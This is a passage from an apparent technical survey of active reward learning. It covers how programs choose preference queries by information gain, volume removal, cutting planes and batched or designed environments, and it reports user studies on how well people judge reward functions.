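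More unknown weights allow more rankings, but still far fewer than if the items could appear in any order. Jamieson and Nowak study a family of rankings that includes linear ones. With d dimensions and m items, the number of possible rankings grows like m to the power 2d, so the number of answers needed grows with d × log m instead of m × log m. In simulations with 100 items and error-free answers, their program never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of answers, because it requested only comparisons that earlier answers had not settled. Picking pairs at random requires comparing almost all of them.

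### What no answer can settle

Even a complete and correct ordering does not fully determine what the designer wants. If Alice ranks the 7-dollar training flight first, the 8-dollar one second and the 6-dollar one third, n lies between 2 and 6. Suppose the agent must later choose between two nonstop flights, one at night for 6 dollars and one by day for 10. The right choice depends on whether n is above 4, which the program cannot learn from error-free comparisons of the training flights, however often it repeats them.

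A designer who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If Alice follows the choice formula with β at 0.5 and answers the original question a great many times, she picks the day flight in 62% of cases, and only n = 3 produces that percentage. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this kind of noise reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, while error-free comparisons reveal only which is better. They stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If Alice's β is really 1, she picks the day flight 73% of the time, and a program that assumes 0.5 infers that n is 4. She would also have to answer afresh each time, which is unlikely if she remembers her earlier answers.

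When chance affects the outcome, the order of trajectories can be too little information to identify the best policy. With a weight of −1 on grass, the delivery robot does better on average by taking the path, but with a weight of −0.25 it does better by trying the gate. Yet both weights put single runs in the same order. A run through the open gate scores best (−10 with the first weight, −7 with the second), then the path (−11), then a run that finds the gate closed (−14). A discrete query can separate the two cases if the designer judges the policies by their averages, because V(w) is an average over runs.

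If two candidates lead to the same policy, they have the same V(w), so the designer's choice between them leaves the posterior unchanged. A model can also discard information by design. Wilde, Kulić and Smith group together all the weights that have the same best path, which in Alice's training environment would put n = 0 and n = 3 in one group. When an answer favours some weights in a group and counts against others, their model gives that answer a probability of one half for the whole group. This suits their goal of finding the best path for one known task, but it would discard the information about night flights that Alice's agent needs for its next purchase.

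Alice's answers also don't reveal the scale of the reward. Doubling all of her weights and halving β leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the program can't distinguish strong preferences with unreliable answers from weak preferences with reliable ones. This doesn't harm the agent's behaviour, and the program can fix the price weight at −1 and estimate β from choices between flights that differ only in price.

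Comparisons of complete runs can't show how the reward is divided among the steps, either. If the delivery robot gained 5 points on reaching the gate and lost 5 on leaving it, the total for every completed delivery would stay the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that this ambiguity is also harmless in the ideal case where the designer sees everything that happens, follows the choice formula and makes unlimited comparisons. The comparisons then determine the best policy even when they don't determine the reward for each step.

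Features that never vary in the training environment, such as lava, are a more serious problem, because their weights drop out of every comparison. If two features always occur together, as when the night flights in the training environment are exactly the budget flights, the answers reveal only the sum of their weights. The agent may then misjudge the first budget flight that leaves by day.

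## Choosing the next comparison

Alice's time is limited, and some questions would waste it. If the program asks her to compare two reward functions that both lead to the 7-dollar flight, her choice leaves the posterior unchanged. The program should therefore estimate how much each possible question is likely to reveal before asking one.

### Information gain

Mindermann and colleagues pick the query with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the true reward function. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. The program calculates entropy by multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

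The program could work out the posterior after every possible answer and see how far the entropy falls on average. A shortcut gives exactly the same number and needs only the probabilities of the answers:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward function were known

To find the average, the program calculates the result assuming each possible reward function in turn is the true one, and weights each result by that function's current probability. The table applies the formula to three questions for Alice, with β = 2. As before, n is the number of dollars she would pay to avoid a night flight, and the program assigns equal probability to n = 3 and n = 0.

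| Options offered to Alice | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty left if n were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tickets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6-dollar night flight with a stop, or 7-dollar night flight without | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6-dollar night flight or 8-dollar day flight, each with a stop | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The program can't predict which of two identical tickets Alice will pick, because she would pick at random. Knowing n wouldn't help, so the second term cancels the first. In the next row, both flights are at night, so the program already knows she will take the nonstop one. Her answer to the last question is hard to predict mainly because n is unknown, and asking her can reduce that uncertainty.

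Without the second term, the identical tickets would score 1 bit against 0.99, so the program would ask Alice to compare them, and she would choose at random. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a program that chooses where an expert should start a demonstration. The paper's grid contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally pointless, so the simulated expert acts at random. When the program used a criterion from earlier work that measured only how unpredictable the expert's actions were, it requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing.

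The second term is only as accurate as the choice model. If β is 0.5 instead of 2, Alice's answers are much noisier, and the gain from the last question in the table falls from 0.66 bits to 0.09. Merker and colleagues refine this model by giving each feature its own β in each query, so that the program can assume a person attends to some features and overlooks others. The program then picks the query with the highest information gain under that assumption.

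The calculation also requires samples from the posterior, which are fairly easy to draw when the reward function has 20 weights but hard when it is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to draw them for neural networks, which makes information gain usable there too.

### Volume removal

An earlier criterion comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their program asks the question that should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. If the designer never errs, each answer leaves one half-space, and the best question splits the remaining probability evenly. If she sometimes errs, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of her answer under those weights. The volume removed is the total probability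 lost in this step, before the program rescales the results to add up to 1. On average this is

expected volume removed = sum over all answers of P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

where P(answer) is the program's prediction. In a driving simulator, the method learned the reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not compose new trajectories for them.

The formula depends only on the predicted answer, so it has the coin-toss problem. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with identical trajectories always achieves the maximum score. For Alice, a question about two identical tickets scores 0.5, while the useful question about the night flight and the day flight scores about 0.495. Her choice between identical tickets removes half the volume, but it removes the same share from every value of n, so rescaling restores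 the original distribution.

Volume removal can still work in practice, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, because the best query is hard to find and the search usually stops at some other query that looks better than its neighbours. Volume removal also tends to produce queries whose options are nearly identical. If every speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The question splits the possibilities evenly, but nobody could answer it reliably, so its information gain is low.

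In simulations of four robot tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Letting these users reply "about equal" helped both methods. Bıyık and colleagues also tested real people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

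Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. If the designer's time is valued in bits, the program should stop as soon as no question is expected to gain more bits than the time needed to answer it is worth. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, because a question can't be expected to provide more information after other answers than before them. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the designer's time is worth.

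These methods choose each question without planning for later ones. Finding the best sequence in advance would mean considering every possible series of answers, and Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for it is known. The bound in *Asking Easy Questions* still guarantees that questions chosen one at a time are at least 95% as informative as the best possible sequence one third as long, if the questions come from a finite set and the program calculates the gains exactly.

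### Cutting planes

Shi and Knox use a cutting-plane method, which avoids probabilities by assuming that the designer answers consistently. Her answers then confine the weights to a region with flat sides. The program finds a point near the middle of this region and generates two runs that a designer with the weights at that point would value equally. Whichever run she prefers, her answer cuts the region along a plane through that point and rules out a large part of it.

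The middle has more than one definition. The analytic centre is the point that maximizes the product of its distances to all the sides. The volumetric centre is harder to describe, but a cut through it removes more volume per question, so Shi and Knox recommend it when answers are very hard to get.

With either centre, the number of questions grows in proportion to

d × log κ, where κ = d × R / ε

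Here d is the number of weights, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The logarithm appears because each halving of a weight's range doubles the precision, and the factor d because every weight has to be narrowed. With 20 weights, an initial size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, κ is 2,000 and d × log₂ κ is about 220. The true number could be several times larger or smaller, because the result leaves out a constant factor.

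The method needs no β and ends with a definite region instead of a set of probabilities. Shi and Knox also count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other. Each cut passes through the inside of the region, so some weights remain whatever the designer says. But this also means the program cannot detect her mistakes, and random answers would leave a region just as small as careful ones would.

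Questions that split the remaining range in the middle can also be hard to answer. If n is known to lie between 2.9 and 3.1, the program would naturally ask whether Alice would pay 3 dollars more to fly by day, but the two options differ in value by at most 10 cents. Because the runs are invented, the program can enlarge the difference, for example by asking whether she would pay 30 dollars more to avoid ten night flights. Under the choice formula, this makes her answer more reliable, though real people may find large totals harder to picture. Shi and Knox report no experiments, with real or simulated designers, so it is unknown how often people answer consistently enough for the method to work.

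*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also composes its questions instead of choosing them from a fixed pool, but avoids ambiguous pairs because people answer them unreliably. Its tests cover artificial preferences, text summaries and tuning a robot's controls.

### Building a query from reward functions

A discrete query can contain more than two reward functions, which makes the search larger. Mindermann and colleagues draw the reward functions from a pool of 100, so there are about 75 million possible queries of five. Their program builds a query greedily. It starts with a random reward function, tries adding each of the others, and keeps the one that raises the information gain the most, repeating until the query is full. Building a query of five this way takes only about 400 calculations of the gain.

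The experiments covered flight shopping, with 100 flights and 20 features, and the navigation task. In the navigation task, the agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, and should stay near hot objects and away from cold ones. The features are the agent's distances to the objects, so the 20 unknown weights represent how hot or cold each object is.

In most experiments, the program started with a million possible true reward functions, including the actual one, and treated them all as equally probable. A simulated designer answered 20 queries according to the choice formula with β at 0.5. After each answer, the program averaged the possible reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planned with the average in 100 test environments, which had new flights or the same objects in different places. The main measure was regret.

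Small queries chosen at random overtook the full choice after about five answers, and choosing the queries well improved the results further. With five options per query, greedy selection led to much lower regret than random selection, and the advantage grew as answers accumulated. Mindermann and colleagues suggest this is because a random query is unlikely to target the little uncertainty that remains late in the process. Greedy selection also did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries, which takes far longer.

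For a feature query, the program has to decide which weights the designer will set and what values to give the rest. It chooses the free weights greedily, then tries a few random values for the fixed weights and adjusts the best ones step by step to raise the information gain. These adjustments require a planning method that lets the program calculate how a small change in a weight affects behaviour. Optimizing both the choice of free weights and the fixed values gave the lowest regret, but optimizing only the choice of free weight and leaving the others at zero also worked well. Even the slowest version took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

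In the experiment with linear queries and a quadratic true function, which included products of features, feature queries still beat random queries and the full choice. In another test with nonlinear true functions, Mindermann and colleagues added up the regret after each answer. Larger discrete queries substantially reduced this total, and feature queries did well even with a single free weight. But the simulated designer followed the same formula no matter how many options she had, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

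The experiments also favoured the method in other ways. The true function was on the program's list, and 20 error-free yes-or-no answers can identify one item among a million. A choice among five options can give more than twice as much information as a yes-or-no answer. The program also knew the designer's β, and every feature varied in training. The results therefore show that the selection rule works well when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how many questions a real designer would have to answer.

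### Several questions or environments at once

Choosing each question separately can keep the designer waiting, because the program has to update the posterior and search again after every answer. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, report that participants in an earlier study raised concerns about the speed. The paper's program chooses a batch of questions, typically ten, before the designer answers any of them. Several people who share preferences can then answer at the same time.

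The ten questions with the highest information gain make a poor batch because they are often nearly identical, so one answer makes the others redundant. Checking every batch is impossible because there are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten questions from 200. One quicker method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten remain. The preferred method builds the batch by adding questions that are informative and unlike those already in it. With either method, the program can't use the answer to one question in a batch to choose another, so it needs more questions in total than if it asked them one at a time.

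*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method of Mindermann and colleagues to batches of environments. The program collects several environments that the agent has encountered in use and chooses one query for all of them. The designer then says, for each environment, which of the reward functions in the query leads to the best behaviour there. The program updates the posterior after each answer and carries it over to the next batch.

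Liampas tested this on a 12 by 12 grid with a simulated designer. With a single training environment, the original method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward function. With batches, the program identified it every time:

| Arrangement | Queries needed | Separate answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | about 50, without full identification | about 50 |
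| Batches of 5 environments, 5 queries per batch | 6 | 30 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 query per batch | 3 | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 queries per batch | 1 | 10 |

The drop from 50 queries to 6 overstates the reduction in the designer's work, because the designer still has to give 30 answers. The other two arrangements require fewer answers, apparently because almost every answer concerns a new environment. In the 30-answer arrangement, the designer answers five different queries about the same five environments before the next batch arrives. In all the arrangements, Liampas chose queries with a method that takes less computation than the best one available, so the original method might also need fewer than 50 queries with better selection.

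Liampas tried asking for a single answer for the whole batch, which would be less work. The simulated designer picked the function with the highest total reward over all the environments, but the posterior never settled on one function. Such a question would also be hard for a real designer to answer, because the same reward function may lead to the best behaviour in one environment and the worst in another.

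Batches can help with features that are missing from the first environments, as lava was. In one experiment, each batch introduced new features, and the program reached optimal behaviour after about 40 answers. Until it has learned about a new feature, a cautious planner steers the agent away from states whose reward is uncertain. In these tests, the planner sometimes kept the agent close to its starting point instead of letting it pursue its goal.

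### Asking only what affects behaviour

Some facts about the true reward function don't affect what the agent should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person in only four steps. It can reach a cherry and an apple, or the same cherry and some corn, but it can't reach a pear. A program designed to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods. To choose the better route, it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

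The method draws reward functions from the posterior and finds a near-optimal policy for each. It picks the two of these policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference. The question can be a comparison or a request for a rating, and it need not involve the two policies directly.

The method did especially well in two simulated tasks where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, its regret was 2.4 with a swimming robot and 2.2 with a four-legged one. Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward function gave regrets of 13.3 and 17.2, no better than choosing them at random. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, while this one's first questions covered the area near the start and later ones moved on as the robot's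 behaviour improved.

This efficiency required a lot of planning. The runs took about 40 hours, compared with 2 or 3 for the simpler methods, because the program kept updating its set of policies. When it computed the policies only once, at the beginning, the time fell to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but regret rose to 7.6 and 12, respectively. In a driving task, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. In a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few tasks.

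This method would be a poor choice for Alice. Her proxy shows that n is below 6, so every remaining candidate policy buys the 7-dollar flight in the training environment. No answer could change that purchase, so the program would have no reason to ask about night flights, even though it needs that information for the next trip. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed to find a good policy for one environment may not be the best for learning a reward function that works in others. They suggest that future versions could aim for good policies across a range of environments.

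*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar approach in medicine. Its program asks clinicians which of two sets of patient outcomes is better, choosing the question expected to reveal the most about a treatment's effect, averaged over the patients it is meant for. An agent that shops for flights could average over the lists of flights it is likely to encounter, if its designer can describe those lists.

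Developers face a related choice when they collect comparisons of answers written by language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a rule called InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest range of plausible probabilities that one answer will be preferred, regardless of how good the answers are. A pair known to be equally likely to go either way therefore scores low. Another rule, double Thompson sampling, draws a plausible score for each answer at random and picks the answer with the highest score, then repeats the draw until it picks a different answer to complete the pair. This directs more of the questions to answers that may be good. Methods that choose pairs by their possible regret also aim to find good behaviour rather than the complete reward function.

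### Choosing the environment too

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program choose both the trajectories and the environment in which they take place. For Alice, the program could invent a list on which the only nonstop flights are one at night for 6 dollars and one by day for 8. The best flight on this list depends on n, so comparing the two gives the program information about n that it could not get from the original training environment.

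For a given environment, the program draws many sets of weights from the posterior and keeps a smaller number that differ strongly from each other. It plans a trajectory for each set as if its weights were the true ones, then calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories. The pair with the highest gain becomes the candidate question for that environment.

To find a good environment, the program repeats this process with different settings, such as the positions of objects on a table. After each attempt, it updates a statistical model that predicts the information gain from the settings. It uses the model to choose the next environment, favouring those whose predicted gain is high or very uncertain. At the end, it shows the designer the best pair it has found.

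Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | What the program can change | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Positions of objects | 0.979 |
| Delivering food through streets | Road surfaces | 0.906 |

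The correlation passed 0.95 within 4 questions in the landing task and within 10 in the coffee task. The delivery task needed about 16 questions because it involves several kinds of surface. A simpler method, which planned for the average of the possible weights and added some random variation, levelled off at about 0.6 and produced no useful questions after about the first eight.

Both parts of CRED contributed to these results. Learning was slower or less accurate when the program could not change the environment, and also when it could but planned only for the average weights. Choosing environments at random was generally worse than searching for informative ones, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did at least as well. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, which made them more varied, but people in a user study found them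 harder to interpret.

The program can reveal a preference only if it can change something relevant to that preference. CRED could ask about lava on a map that has none, as long as someone has included lava among the possible surfaces. The program also needs a simulator that can produce the new environments. Planning takes the most computation. If the program tries 20 environments and keeps 10 sets of weights in each, it has to plan 200 trajectories to find one question. Tung and colleagues used a fast trajectory planner for the coffee task and value iteration on a street map for the deliveries, but they trained agents by reinforcement learning for the landing task. They list the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest evaluating the environments in parallel.

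## What designers can judge when shown a reward function

A well-chosen question helps only if the designer can tell which option is better. Mindermann and colleagues used a formula in place of a human designer to answer the questions in their experiments. Studies with real people suggest that reading a reward function is hard, even for people trained in reinforcement learning and even when the function consists of four numbers.

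### Practitioners working by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers also watched 30 people from four American universities, mostly doctoral students, design reward functions this way. Each participant had an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid task, with a $10 bonus for the ten best.

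In this task, food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so the designer chooses only four numbers.

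Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a function that was wrong in at least one layout of the grid, meaning that even a perfect planner would have done worse with it than with the task's own measure of success. The share of functions that worked fell from 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners. Alice's flight proxy had the same problem. Booth and colleagues count the participants' results as support for inverse reward design.

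One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The numbers rank the four conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and keep drinking. An agent there earns 0.3 on most steps. If it leaves for the food, it becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, and then loses a point on every step of the way back when it is hungry. The participant had confused reward with value, as a designer may do when answering a bound query. Many others made the same mistake: 83% of the participants talked about how good each condition was in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

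Participants were also poor at recognising which of their own functions was best. They tried about four each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier function that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One of them rejected a function that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs and submitted one that produced about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

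This may have less to do with poor judgement than with what the participants were looking at, since a trained agent's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward function. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed while training with them, then ranked them again after changing one setting, the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

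For a discrete query, this dependence on the planning algorithm does less harm if the designer judges the policy that the program found for each option. The choice formula uses the values of those same policies, so her answer is good evidence about her wishes even when a better algorithm would have found different ones. Her answer is weaker evidence if she answers from the weights and imagines behaviour that the program's policies don't show.

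### Choosing between two functions

The participants in that study wrote their own functions, which should be harder than comparing two finished ones. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, again with Hungry-Thirsty. All 11 participants had done reinforcement learning research. They read about the task, played it and studied a ranking of 12 recorded runs, which they were told came from a domain expert. Then they saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. They could go back to the ranking and its video clips at any time.

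The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained with the chosen reward function performed better on the task than agents trained with the other. They trained agents with three algorithms and many different settings to keep luck from affecting the result.

When participants saw only the reward functions, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, although three got every pair right. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

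The two functions in each pair differed greatly in performance. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse function were free of hunger for fewer than 2 steps out of 200, compared with between 30 and 52 steps for the better function. In one pair, the only difference was that one function gave 1.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty and the other gave none. Agents averaged 32 steps free of hunger without those points but only 1 with them, presumably because they stayed at the water. The same flaw appears in all 11 pairs, so a designer who knew to look for it could have judged all 11 correctly.

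### The trajectory alignment coefficient

In two other conditions, participants also saw a score for each function, which Muslimani and colleagues call the trajectory alignment coefficient. To calculate it, a program takes every pair of runs that the expert has compared and checks whether the reward function puts them in the same order. If there are no ties,

coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

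The result is 1 if the expert and the function agree on every pair, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When there are ties, the denominator becomes

√((S + O + F) × (S + O + E))

where S and O are the numbers of pairs in the same and in the opposite order, F is the number tied only under the function, and E the number tied only for the expert.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash.

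| | Reward function | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Second | Gamble | Parked |
| Third | Parked | Gamble |
| Worst | Crash | Crash |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The function orders five of them as the person does but reverses the gamble and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A penalty of more than 90 points for a crash would make the gamble worth less than staying parked and raise the coefficient to 1. But the score also depends on which outcomes are compared. Without the gamble, the function would have scored 1 even with the penalty at 50.

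The coefficient can reveal a mistake that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. On Alice's three training flights, her price-only function scores −0.33 because it orders only one of the three pairs as she does. With her second proxy, the agent buys the right ticket, but the proxy scores only 0.33 because it puts the other two flights in the wrong order. But the program can't calculate this score without Alice's preference between those two, which is what the discrete query is meant to find out.

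Doubling every reward leaves the coefficient unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses to speed up learning without changing the best policy, also leaves it unchanged as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. A designer therefore sees the same score for functions that differ only in these harmless ways.

### How much the score helped

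One of the two conditions with a score also included a plot showing where the function's ranking of the runs differed from the expert's.

| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| Functions and scores | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| Functions, scores and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

The improvements in accuracy and self-rated workload were statistically significant. The time savings were not, and they exclude the time needed to produce a ranking. Six participants spent longer when they had only the functions and no score, and still chose worse. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best, but the plot hardly affected accuracy. Each participant apparently made four choices per condition, so the difference between 93% and 95% would be about one choice out of 44.

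The 93% is weak evidence of participants' own judgment, because the score nearly gave them the answer. Muslimani and colleagues produced the "expert" ranking of the 12 runs by counting steps without hunger, not by asking a person, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. Participants only had to pick the function with the higher score.

A real designer has no such key, so somebody has to rank the runs according to her wishes. A full ranking of 12 runs determines the order of 66 pairs. Scores are less reliable when they are based on fewer runs. In Hungry-Thirsty, the average correlation with scores based on 1,200 runs was 0.83 for 12 runs and 0.93 for 25. A task with more varied behaviour might need more runs.

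The 65% is more informative about designers, but it comes from 11 people and one small grid. Their task could have been harder than Alice's, because they had to work out someone else's preferences from a ranking, whereas she knows at least implicitly what she wants. It could also have been easier than most, because Hungry-Thirsty has an unusually clear goal and only four weights.

The participants in this study never saw how an agent trained with either reward function would behave, so they had to predict it from the weights. Their poor results therefore support Mindermann and colleagues' decision to let the designer answer every query by looking at behaviour, but they don't show how well she would judge it.

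### Tuning eight weights

A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a real person's preferences and a harder task. The task was Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent must land a small spacecraft on a pad. The reward function has eight weights, for features such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any rewards or other measurements. The 11 participants, all practitioners with advanced degrees, studied 15 of these pairs and then tuned the weights to match the researcher's preferences.

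After every adjustment to the weights, each participant saw the new total reward for each run in every pair. Six participants also saw the alignment coefficient. The other five could have worked out roughly the same measure by counting the correctly ordered pairs, so the study tests the value of a summary more than that of extra information.

The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights. Agents from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the group without it, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.042). Participants with the score also reported a lower workload, averaging 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, while those without it averaged 4.1. The group with the score made 44 adjustments on average, and the other group made 50.

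The individual results, in order of the final coefficient, look less tidy:

| Final coefficient | Saw the score? | Successful landings | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | 54 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | 21 |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | no | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% | 80 |
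| 0.81 | yes | 99% | 89 |

The 20% average comes entirely from one person, and one more success in that group would have doubled it. The difference between 44 and 50 adjustments means little because individuals made from 5 to 89, and the person who made 5 produced a function that succeeded every time.

The coefficient also predicted success only loosely. A function that scored 0.61 led to no successful landings, while one that scored 0.62 led to success in every attempt. The function that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. A designer could choose it because it fairly describes what she wants, but it is hard to learn from. The agent succeeded in only 17% of attempts, probably because an agent that starts out landing badly gets no hint of how to improve.

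The program could update the score immediately because it only had to add up rewards for clips it already had. Muslimani and colleagues ruled out training a new agent after each adjustment because it would have taken too long for an interactive study. However, the clips contain only what earlier agents did, so the score cannot show whether the new weights reward a trick that none of those agents found.

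Once someone has compared 148 pairs of runs, a person may not need to tune the weights at all. Muslimani and colleagues had a program learn the eight weights directly from those comparisons. Agents trained with the learned functions landed on the pad in 70% of attempts when the program maximised a smooth version of the coefficient, and in 50% when it used the standard method, though this difference was not significant. The 70% rate was about as high as for functions tuned by people who had the score, and significantly higher than for functions tuned by people who didn't.

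A person who looks at the weights may still notice something that no clip shows. If Alice's screen had listed every feature with its weight, she might have spotted the zero next to night flights. This would check the function, but the program would still need her judgements of behaviour to learn how large the weight should be.

### What the screen could show

The obvious remedy is to show the designer what each function makes the agent do. Mindermann and colleagues expect that she can inspect the resulting policies and answer almost perfectly when there are only a few options. Liampas considers it very difficult to judge a reward function by its weights and suggests a screen that displays the best trajectory for each function. The screen would also highlight the steps where the trajectories differ most and describe larger patterns in the behaviour, possibly with the help of a separate machine-learning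 model. Neither proposal has been tested with real designers.

The results from Hungry-Thirsty suggest that showing designers one trajectory per function would not be enough. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues gave −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This function works when the food is close to the water, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy under it is to stay hungry but not thirsty. A designer who saw only a run from the easy layout would have no reason to reject the function, so the screen should also include runs from the hard layouts.

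Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested highlighting in *FARPLS*, though with robot trajectories instead of reward functions. Their initial study of 12 people suggested that people comparing videos of a robot may overlook inconspicuous features and settle on biased criteria. They then built a system that adds information about the task's features to the videos. In a test with 42 people, each of whom compared 105 pairs of pick-and-place movements, those who used the system noticed more relevant details than those with an ordinary screen. Their answers were also more consistent, without a significant increase in mental effort. Lyu and colleagues could add this information because they knew which features might matter. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, as when a designer ignores night flights in every comparison.

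Another approach is to show many behaviours at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges an agent's behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user picks two groups from the chart, and the program plays them side by side. In a study with experts, participants expressed 87% more preferences in the same time than with a screen that showed one pair at a time. Agents trained on these preferences earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on the pairwise preferences. The results suggest that comparing groups helps, but the study was too small to be conclusive, and the experts were again judging behaviour without seeing any reward functions.

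Mindermann and colleagues imagined sliders with a live preview for feature queries, but existing tools provide only parts of this. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) links a map of sampled behaviours to a detailed view of the ones the user selects, and uses the user's choices to tune the reward. In a simulation with no human users, it needed fewer queries than other methods to reach the best solution. People using *MyoInteract* (2026), a tool for training simulated users of computer interfaces, set up the task with sliders, which they found intuitive. They also found videos of the resulting behaviour helpful for judging how well the training had worked. These opinions about ease of use don't establish whether people set the sliders correctly.

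A live preview of the agent's behaviour would need a policy for every position of the slider, so the planner would have to be very fast or the policies computed in advance. The Lunar Lander study offers a compromise that takes less computation, in which the recorded runs stay the same and only their scores change as the designer moves the slider. The designer would then see how the weights rank those runs, but not how a new agent using the weights would behave.

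Explanations could supplement the videos. For example, bars could show how much each part of the reward contributes to a decision. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that compared such bars with highlighted images in a simple strategy game. According to the paper, no experiment known at the time had compared a broad range of explanations across several tasks.

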